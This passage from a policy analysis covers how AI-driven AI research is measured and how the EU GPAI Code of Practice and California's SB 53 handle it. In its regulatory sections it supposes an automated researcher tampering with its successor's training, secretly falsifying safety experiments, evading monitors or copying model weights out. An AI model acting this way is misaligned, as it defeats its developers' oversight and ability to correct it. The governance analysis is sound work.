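A developer can also ask its researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. In an earlier system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, Anthropic had reported a median of two times and a mean above three times among heavy users. A few very high answers probably pulled up the mean.

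Survey answers about how much AI helps depend on what respondents think they are estimating. A survey by METR (2026) separated speed, the difference in how long tasks take, from value, the worth of the work to a researcher's team or leadership. Suppose a researcher uses AI to draw twenty extra charts in an hour that would have taken two days by hand. The speed-up is large, but it overstates the benefit because nobody would have spent two days on those charts. Speed can also understate the benefit if AI makes more valuable work possible.

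People are not very good at judging either quantity. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks with AI tools, but tended to believe the tools were helping. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown matters little now, but the misjudgement is a reason to distrust self-reports.

METR began repeating the experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why METR does not trust the results. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and these were probably the people it helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The result was therefore probably a lower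 bound on how much AI speeds up developers. Controlled trials are the best check on self-reports, but they become harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

These weaknesses matter when a developer relies on a survey for its safety case. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR judged that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and the general difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

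### Records of internal work

Companies can examine what their AI agents do instead of relying on people's impressions. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to review its researchers' sessions with coding agents. For each task, the classifier estimates how long a person would have needed and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI then excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes and calculates success rates by task length.

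OpenAI reported in November that in October its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that success varied widely by type of task, with the agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. In the six months before September, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

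These rates describe only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers don't delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, the rates overstate how often agents would succeed across research as a whole. Researchers may also delegate harder tasks as agents get better, in which case the rates understate the improvement. Excluding uncertain outcomes probably also inflates the rates, because success is hardest to judge on open-ended tasks.

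Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI does. In a September post, it estimated that Claude led less than 1% of this work in February and 26% in August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the work by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. But six months is a short period to extrapolate from, and the easiest work is usually automated first, so later progress may be slower. The percentages also depend on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A model with poor research judgement may lead a project badly and then miss the problems when grading it.

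Other internal records measure how much researchers use AI. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by October that had risen to $2,400. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work shows that use of agents had grown in every category since January, especially for technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning still accounted for a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

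An increase in coding and agent use does not necessarily mean more research. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that code per contributor at OpenAI rose about as steeply as agent use, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled out. Grendel1209 argues that this should lower confidence in the claim that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, since OpenAI has models nearly as good and ought to see a similar effect. The argument is reasonable, but the number of experiments also depends on the supply of chips, and better-chosen experiments can speed up progress without becoming more numerous.

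How much research does extra code buy? In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its code output had risen eightfold. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and that coding and other work combine according to a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas. If code output rises by a factor *M* while other work stays the same, total research output rises by a factor of *M*^β. With half the time spent on coding, that is

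8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up half of the work could at most double the output. Kwa's figure is higher because the formula allows extra code to make up for some human thought, for example when a researcher tries five versions of an idea instead of working out which is best. The data provide some support for this, because code output more than doubled, which could not have happened if other work were a strict bottleneck and nobody wrote unnecessary code.

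The weak point is the assumption that the new code is as useful as the old. A commenter on the note said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. Kwa also says that others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions.

### Trends in overall progress

Anthropic's pace test concerns the speed of AI progress, which analysts usually estimate from benchmark scores. They combine many benchmarks into one index, plot each model's score against its date, fit one line to the earlier models and another to the recent ones, and compare the slopes. The trend reflects the whole research process, including the parts that nobody knows how to test separately.

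In the autumn, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks without payment. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

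The interval covers only statistical noise. Different but defensible ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

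AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress, but the apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the causes simply add up, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase relative to the old pace, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

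The shape of the curve also matters, because a self-reinforcing loop would continue in later models, whereas a single large jump, such as a company might get from training a much bigger model, would not. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fitted the data quite well. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no acceleration afterwards, but not against a jump combined with acceleration.

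The scale of a benchmark index is somewhat arbitrary. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but a ten-point gain at the top of an index may not represent as much progress as a ten-point gain at the bottom. Trends also show changes late, because models reflect research done months before their release.

Outsiders see the trend even later. Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. That explanation could no longer be defended once the scores of unreleased models were included. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to 1.9.

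System cards vary in how much they reveal. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. According to FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 4 Argon, which is more recent than its judgement on Gemini 3 Pro, lists both of the company's levels for machine learning R&D as not reached. OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page system card for GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention this.

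### Why the results diverge

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Anthropic's staff said in March that they were producing four times as much. Under Cotra's square-root formula, four times the labour doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, which normally accounts for half of overall progress. If the other half, growth in computing power, continues at its old rate, overall progress becomes (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 times as fast. Using Kwa's factor of 2.83 instead of four would give about 1.3. Staff could therefore be producing four times as much while the company's models improve only 1.5 times as fast.

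The difference between tidy and messy work is harder to resolve. Benchmark tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, while real research tasks often depend on unwritten knowledge and goals that change along the way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons that benchmarks imply with data on real tasks from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A model that could do a 33-hour benchmark task at that reliability would manage only about one hour of OpenAI's real work. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because OpenAI has an AI system estimate how long its tasks would take a person, but the gap is too large to ignore and is consistent with the shadow evaluations.

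The failed papers are consistent with METR's estimate of the pace, because people still choose the research directions at these companies and AI can speed up everything else. The estimate also applies only to progress on well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest. Models may be improving twice as fast on work with clear answers and much more slowly on the judgement that full automation would require. That seems the most likely reading of the present evidence, and it would mean that acceleration is well under way but automation in the strict sense is not close to complete.

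### Whether an outsider could check a legal threshold

If a law attaches duties to a threshold, the threshold must be measurable, as the EU Code requires of its risk tiers, and someone other than the developer must be able to check it. The argument against a legal threshold for AI research ability is that no existing measurement is good enough. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below Anthropic's threshold of two, but its uncertainty interval extends well to either side, and the result can range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of benchmarks. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose an analysis that gave a low enough result without falsifying anything.

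Even an honest summary can mislead. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. A regulator with only the public version would have had no reason to look closer. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

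But this objection is mainly an argument against setting the threshold at a twofold acceleration. Data that cannot distinguish a 1.9-fold acceleration from a 2.1-fold one are much better at distinguishing a 1.9-fold acceleration from none. A lower threshold with lighter duties, such as reporting or an outside review, would require less precision, and errors would have less serious consequences.

A threshold based on ability would also be easier to measure than one based on pace, because it requires no historical baseline and no estimate of how much of a trend is due to AI. A rule could, for example, specify a success rate on unaided research tasks of a certain length, which OpenAI already estimates. An inspector could have independent experts regrade a random sample of the tasks. The developer would still influence which tasks its agents received, so the inspector would also want some tests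 from outside the company. Shadow evaluations suit this purpose because researchers keep producing new unpublished papers. However, these evaluations are slow and expensive, and regulators would need many more than two.

Access to evidence is an easier problem to solve than measurement. METR has shown that a small team can examine a company's evidence in under three months. But the team lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February case also relied substantially on non-public evidence. A regulator with the power to demand documents could read this evidence without publishing it. The company's secrets would be protected from competitors, but the company would no longer control what the regulator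 sees.

A law can decide who has the burden of proof when tests leave it uncertain whether a model has crossed the threshold. If duties apply only once someone proves that it has, saturated tests and wide intervals favour the developer. If duties apply unless the developer can show that it has not, they still apply when results are inconclusive, and the developer has a reason to build better tests. Some developers would then face duties for models that are in fact below the threshold, which is easier to justify for reporting and outside review than for a halt to development.

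## How the EU Code of Practice treats automated AI research

The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible cause of systemic risk, but not as a systemic risk itself. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers that have signed the Code must consider this ability when they assess whether people could lose control of a model, but they do not have to set a threshold for it. The first draft came much closer to requiring one.

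### What the AI Act requires

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their physical infrastructure secure. The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. It also covers the "sources" of those risks, and the Code classes AI research ability as a source.

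A risk is systemic under Article 3(65) if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through the businesses that build on its models to their customers. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities.

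Automated AI research easily meets the condition about capabilities, because only the most advanced models can do much of it. It is less clear that it meets the condition about the value chain. If a company loses track of what its automated researchers are doing, the harm begins inside the company and reaches customers only through the models that the research produces. Regulators and developers could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough.

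Recital 110 of the Act helps the regulator, although recitals only guide the interpretation of an EU law and create no duties by themselves. It lists risks that international approaches have identified, including models copying themselves or training other models. It lists this risk separately from control problems that arise when a model does not follow human intent. Training another model is only one stage of AI research, but the wording suggests that legislators were already thinking about something close to recursive self-improvement when they passed the Act in 2024.

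### From listed risk to source

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., November 2024) listed six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic: automated AI research, cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, loss of control, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The drafters were concerned that automated AI research could greatly speed up AI development, and that the most capable models might then develop in unpredictable ways.

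Under the first draft, signatories would also have sorted the dangerous capabilities they identified into tiers of severity, with at least one tier at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. They would have estimated when they would build a model that triggered their warning indicators. Because automated AI research was on the list of risks, a developer would have found it hard to leave that capability out of its thresholds.

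The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published a month later by the same group, cut the list to five risks. It moved automated AI research into a risk called "loss of human oversight", alongside deception and the evasion of oversight, and also added it to a separate list of capabilities that may cause systemic risk. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept this arrangement but restored the name "loss of control", which stakeholders had found clearer. It also dropped large-scale discrimination from the mandatory list, leaving the four risks that the final Code calls "specified systemic risks".

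The final text of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes listed in Appendix 1.4 include misalignment, self-replication, self-improvement, and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". Appendix 1.3.1 lists fourteen capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk, including the ability to self-improve (under point 10) and the ability to automate AI research and development (point 11).

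| Version | Where automated AI research appears | What the drafters feared from it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One of six listed systemic risks | A much faster pace of development, with unpredictable results |
| December 2024 | Part of "loss of human oversight"; also a source | Much faster AI research, with unpredictable results |
| March 2025 | Part of "loss of control"; also a source | New high-risk models emerging unpredictably, without adequate safeguards |
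| July 2025 (final) | A possible cause of loss of control; also a source | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model |

The place of AI research on the list changed only once, in December 2024, but the drafters kept changing how they described the danger. By March 2025 they no longer mentioned speed, and by July they had also dropped unpredictable development, leaving only the danger that humans can no longer direct a model. Whether this leaves a gap depends on how much of the harm from automated research comes from speed alone.

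The drafters gave a general reason for the change in December. They said they had clarified that model capabilities "are not risks in themselves" but belong in the analysis of risk. They added that many of the listed capabilities also have beneficial uses, and that a model can have them without posing a systemic risk. They did not mention AI research by name, but it is fairly safe to infer that the reason applies to it.

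The distinction is logically sound. Knowledge of virology is a capability, and the risk is that someone uses it to start an epidemic. The Code pairs other capabilities with harms in the same way, treating offensive cyber capabilities as a source of risk and large-scale cyberattacks as a risk. The first draft's label, "Automated use of models for AI research", names an activity, not a harm, so the drafters needed to find a harm to go with it. But this does not explain why they chose loss of control rather than, for example, the arrival of dangerous capabilities before society has defences against them, which was much closer to their original concern.

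### What commenters asked for

Most of the public argument was about loss of control as a whole and about fundamental rights. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, thought the first draft favoured catastrophic and national security risks over harms with better evidence. CDT (2024) called loss of control broad and vague and wanted the drafters to put risks to fundamental rights first. The following March, it objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that recital 110 mentions discrimination and privacy but the mandatory list contained neither.

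In its comments on the third draft (*EU AI Act*, 2025), the AI platform Hugging Face asked the drafters to move loss of control from the mandatory list of risks to the optional list, at least until the Code's next review two years later. It described the risk as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It also argued that developers cannot prove they have been diligent without a scientific consensus on how to test for the risk. Large companies, it said, could produce results loosely related to the topic, while small and open developers could not.

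The drafters did not accept this request. Accepting it would also have removed AI research from the mandatory list, because they had already placed it under loss of control. The science fiction argument looks weaker now, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's own platform sixteen months later. The argument about testing is stronger, because developers still have no agreed way to measure AI research ability, let alone the chance that it leads to a loss of control.

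Civil society groups warned in a joint letter published by CDT (2025) that if some risks were optional, providers could argue that they did not need to share information about the ones they had not selected. The groups were thinking of fundamental rights, but their warning also matters for automated research because it applies to any risk that a signatory has to add to the list itself.

### One model under the final text

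Suppose a signatory is about to release a new model that already runs most of its staff's experiments. The model completes about half of the research tasks that would take a person several hours. It follows instructions and shows no sign of hiding anything.

Under Measure 2.1, the signatory first identifies the systemic risks the model poses. It must include the four specified risks, one of which is loss of control, whatever it thinks of them. It must also look for further risks, using the five broad types in the Act, information about similar models and past incidents, and any relevant information it has received from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel. For every risk it identifies, it must then write scenarios of how the harm might come about.

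At this stage the signatory can hardly ignore the model's research ability, because Appendix 1.4 names the autonomous creation of AI models as a possible cause of loss of control. A careful signatory would therefore include a scenario in which the model, working as a researcher, tampers with the training of its successor. Commitment 3 then requires the signatory to gather outside information, run state-of-the-art evaluations that include open-ended testing, and estimate how likely and severe the harm is.

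Next the signatory decides whether each risk is acceptable, using systemic risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must be defined by what a model can do, though they may also include the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other metrics. In its framework, the signatory must describe the safeguards each tier would require and justify its claim that using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

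When the signatory compares the model with its tiers, it must leave a safety margin for weak tests, safeguards that may fail and improvements after the assessment. Suppose one tier for AI research included a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the earlier pace, just below that tier, but a margin of more than about 5% would lead the signatory to treat the tier as reached. The margin therefore puts some of the burden of uncertain evidence on the developer, which Anthropic's own policy does not clearly do.

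Finally, Measure 4.2 allows the signatory to continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must first take measures to make them acceptable. These include adding safeguards, restricting or withdrawing the model as necessary, and then repeating the whole assessment. On paper this is firmer than most of what the companies have promised voluntarily. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors, and Measure 4.2 contains no such condition. (How much of this applies to a model that the company never releases is a separate question.)

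### A tier for loss of control need not measure AI research

Measure 4.2 depends entirely on tiers that the signatory writes. The signatory must have at least one tier for loss of control, but the Code does not require that tier to concern AI research ability.

Consider two tiers that a signatory might choose:

- The model can evade the company's monitoring in more than one in a hundred attempts.
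- The model can complete, without help, half of the research tasks that would take a skilled person a month.

Both tiers describe measurable capabilities, and the model in the example has reached neither. A signatory that adopts only the tier about monitoring satisfies the wording of Measure 4.1. Its later models could take over nearly all of the company's research without reaching that tier, provided they remained bad at evading the monitors. The company would have briefly discussed automated research in its scenarios and then continued as before.

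The monitoring tier is a defensible choice. If loss of control is the harm, a model's ability to escape control is arguably a more direct sign of that harm than its skill at research. Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness is similar. But oversight can also fail without any evasion, because the models produce more work than people can check.

The AI Office could reasonably argue that a tier for evasion alone is not enough. Measure 4.1 calls for "appropriate" tiers, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, by reference to best practice, the state of the art or something better. Several leading developers already have thresholds for AI research, so a framework without one could fall short of the state of the art. Under the recitals, signatories are also to interpret every measure in light of its purpose. Finally,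 a signatory must justify its tiers, which would be harder if they left out a cause of loss of control that the Code names.

These are good arguments, but they concern whether a developer's tiers are adequate, and the Code does not require a tier for AI research. If it did, the AI Office could check whether a framework had one. Instead, the Office would have to persuade a developer, and perhaps eventually a court, that the developer's chosen tiers were inappropriate. The developer could reply that the Code asks for measures proportionate to the risk, and that nobody agrees on how to measure this ability.

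The forecasts have the same weakness. Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. A signatory whose only tier concerns monitoring has to forecast when its models will be able to evade the monitors, but not when it expects to automate its research, although an official forecast of that would be very useful to a regulator.

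### Treating it as a risk of its own

A signatory could also identify automated AI research as a separate systemic risk under the open-ended part of Measure 2.1. It would have to describe a harm and not just an ability. For example, faster research could give criminals new cyber or biological capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. That would be a risk to public security, one of the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1.

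The risk from automated AI research fits the Code's description of systemic risks fairly well. Appendix 1.2 lists characteristics that count towards treating a risk as systemic, including that it grows with model capabilities, that it can set off other systemic risks, and that a small number of actors can trigger it. Another is high velocity, meaning that the risk can materialise quickly enough to outpace mitigations. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in its *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, that faster AI research could outpace safeguards in this way. The danger that one company gains a large private lead is also relevant under the Code, because the examples that signatories must draw on when compiling their list of risks include risks from concentration of power.

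If a signatory does add the risk, it has more freedom in how to judge it. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks, but Measure 4.1 allows other criteria for any other risk if tiers are not suitable. Such criteria would suit a threshold like Anthropic's pace test, which concerns the progress of the whole company rather than the capabilities of one model. However, the duty to forecast applies only to risks with tiers, so a signatory that used other criteria would not have to make forecasts for this risk.

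| | Within loss of control | As a separate systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who puts the risk on the list | The Code | The signatory |
| Are capability tiers compulsory? | Yes | Only if they suit the risk |
| Must the criteria concern AI research? | No | Yes |
| Must the signatory forecast? | Yes, but only for the tiers it has chosen | Only if it uses tiers |

The signatory decides whether to add the risk, and it has a reason not to, because adding it means more work and more exposure. But it must describe its identification process to the AI Office and take into account relevant information from the Office, the scientific panel, or other initiatives that the Office has endorsed for this purpose. The AI Office could therefore make the omission harder to defend by sending every signatory a clear warning about automated research. AISI's primer would have this effect only if it came through an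 endorsed initiative.

### What the AI Office finds out

The Code is stronger on disclosure. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. Two parts of that report concern AI's role in building AI, and neither depends on tiers. Measure 7.1 requires the signatory to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. Measure 7.3 requires a high-level description of how the signatory intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and how future models may differ from current ones.

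So the signatory in the example would have to tell the AI Office that its model runs most of the company's experiments. It would give the Office a report with no redactions except any that national security laws require. For its most capable models on the market, it must usually update the report at least every six months. It must also update the report when the model's use changes so much that the argument that the risks are acceptable no longer holds. The Office would therefore learn considerably more than the public did from the redacted version of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

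The Code does not specify any measurements. One signatory might report that its engineers use the model widely for coding, while another might give success rates by task length and the share of research that AI leads. Both would be supplying a description, but only the second would tell the AI Office much, and the Office could not compare the two companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues identify the same weakness in current reporting rules in general.

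Automating research may also oblige a signatory to review its whole framework. It must do this every twelve months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Measure 1.3 gives the example of a material change in how the signatory develops models, and handing most of the research to AI is surely such a change. However, the example applies only if the signatory can foresee that the change will make the risks from one of its models unacceptable, and it judges what is acceptable by its own criteria. A company with no criterion for AI research could conclude that nothing relevant had changed.

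Commitment 6 requires signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, and the glossary counts AI models as possible insiders. A company whose AI agents have access to its research systems therefore has to plan for one of them trying to copy a model's weights and send them elsewhere. But Commitment 6 is about theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, so an automated researcher that secretly falsified a safety experiment but stole nothing would fall under the assessment of loss of control instead.

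### How signatories' frameworks compare

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

Clymer and colleagues found in April 2025, before the Code was finished, that the five large signatories all addressed AI that improves AI in their own frameworks. The Code therefore cannot be credited with those thresholds, and not all of them fit its definition of a tier. OpenAI's levels come closest, because they describe what a model can do for a researcher or in place of one. Anthropic's replacement test also describes a capability, but its pace test does not and, on a literal reading, could only supplement a tier. Google DeepMind's acceleration level, as worded in version 3.0,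 is hard to call measurable.

Google DeepMind's current framework, like the Code, deals with AI research and misalignment together. But it keeps separate critical levels for research ability, which shows that a developer can combine the two subjects and still set a threshold for each.

xAI's framework of August 2025 is the best example of what the Code permits. It covered loss of control without a separate threshold for AI research, and the wording of Measure 4.1 did not clearly rule this out.

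A signatory that does set a tier for AI research makes a commitment to the AI Office as well as to the public. Measure 1.2 requires it to implement its framework, and its regular reviews must record any failure to do so. It can rewrite the tier, but it must keep the framework at the state of the art, explain how and why it has changed, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. These rules apply only to the framework that the company submits under the Code, which may not be its best-known document. OpenAI, for example, set out separately how its safety work lines up with the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* shortly before enforcement began.

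### Legal force and enforcement

The Code is voluntary and creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Supervision is simpler for signatories because the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. But under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

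Developers that have not signed the Code still have all the duties in Article 55. They must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the Code still affects these developers indirectly, because it informs the Commission's view of whatever they do instead. The paper also finds that existing requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. If providers have that much discretion over biological weapons, which the Code lists by name, they likely have even more over automated research.

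The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but for the first year the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Act gives the Commission four main powers over these developers:

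- It can demand documents and further information (Article 91).
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code (Article 92).
- It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93).
- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

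For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. For automated research, the Commission's power to demand information may matter more than fines. If a Model Report is vague, the Commission can ask for the success rates, usage records and internal forecasts that the company left out.

The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so the lack of a tier for AI research is not enough by itself. The Commission would have to show that the company had failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55. That article's reference to "sources" would help the Commission make that case against a developer that never examined its model's research ability, because the Code lists that ability by name as a source. It would be much harder to challenge a developer that examined the ability and decided that no threshold was needed.

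### Updates and guidance

The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, which points to a first review by the summer of 2027. It can propose updates earlier if the technology or the risks change. The experts who wrote the safety chapter asked for more in their statement on the final text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wanted regular reviews, emergency updates in very rare cases, and continuous guidance on how to comply as the technology develops. They also asked for a unit to follow developments at the frontier, because the AI Office had excellent staff but nobody assigned to this. Two years is a long time between reviews for automated AI research, since Anthropic revised its own threshold twice between February and July 2026.

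The Commission's guidance so far includes detailed work on how companies should carry out the Code. In October 2026 it released *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The AI Office has also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, described in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Both subjects bear on automated research, since companies need people responsible for it and evaluators who can test for it. Neither the report nor the workshop settles which abilities a tier for loss of control should measure.

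The AI Office could settle that without waiting for a new Code, because the recitals require signatories to interpret the safety chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the Act. The Office could state in a short notice that appropriate tiers for loss of control should include at least one for AI research ability. This would not amend the text, but a signatory that disregarded the notice would struggle to justify its framework.

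## How California and New York law treats automated AI research

California's SB 53 does not mention automated AI research, whereas the EU Code names it as a source of risk, so signatories have to consider it. Under SB 53, a developer has to address automated AI research only if it could lead to a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly, or if the developer has written a threshold for it into the framework it publishes under the law. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published such a framework, but they keep their detailed thresholds for AI research in other documents.

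The law's main duties apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates, and that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. This computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

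- It is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- That activity would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, a frontier model would do one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

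Automated research easily meets the condition about the developer's activity, because "development" and "use" include a company running its own models as researchers. It is less clear whether the risk is foreseeable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published thresholds for AI research ability, so they would struggle to argue that they had not considered the danger. But they would have to foresee a particular kind of disaster, not just faster progress. The law also doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material.

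The main obstacle is that SB 53's list of conduct does not include building a better AI model. If a company's models do nearly all of its research, follow instructions and harm nobody, they have done none of the three things on the list, however fast the company's progress becomes. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, but SB 53 has no such catch-all.

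Research ability could still count as a step towards a listed harm. Suppose a research model helps build a successor, and terrorists use the successor to make a virus that kills thousands of people. The successor clearly posed a catastrophic risk, and the research model may have posed one too. The definition refers to the developer's use of "a frontier model" and to an incident involving "a frontier model", but doesn't require them to be the same model. On a literal reading, the developer's use of the first model could materially contribute to harm done with the second. Courts must also construe the law liberally.

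Developers could reply that the research model was only one contribution among many, and that they would assess the successor separately before releasing it. This reply is fairly good if people still examine each new model closely, but much weaker if the research model also ran the safety tests.

The single-incident condition excludes harm that is large only in total. If faster research gave criminals new hacking tools before companies could defend themselves, a thousand unrelated attacks costing $5 million each would total $5 billion, but no single attack would come close to the legal threshold. The attacks would also be excluded because criminals direct the model, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. The law therefore covers the risk of defences falling behind mainly where it involves weapons of mass destruction, since the model does not have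 to act alone there.

A large private lead for one company fits the definition even less. An unfair advantage in business or persuasion need not injure anyone or destroy property, and under SB 53 a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

### Evading the developer's control

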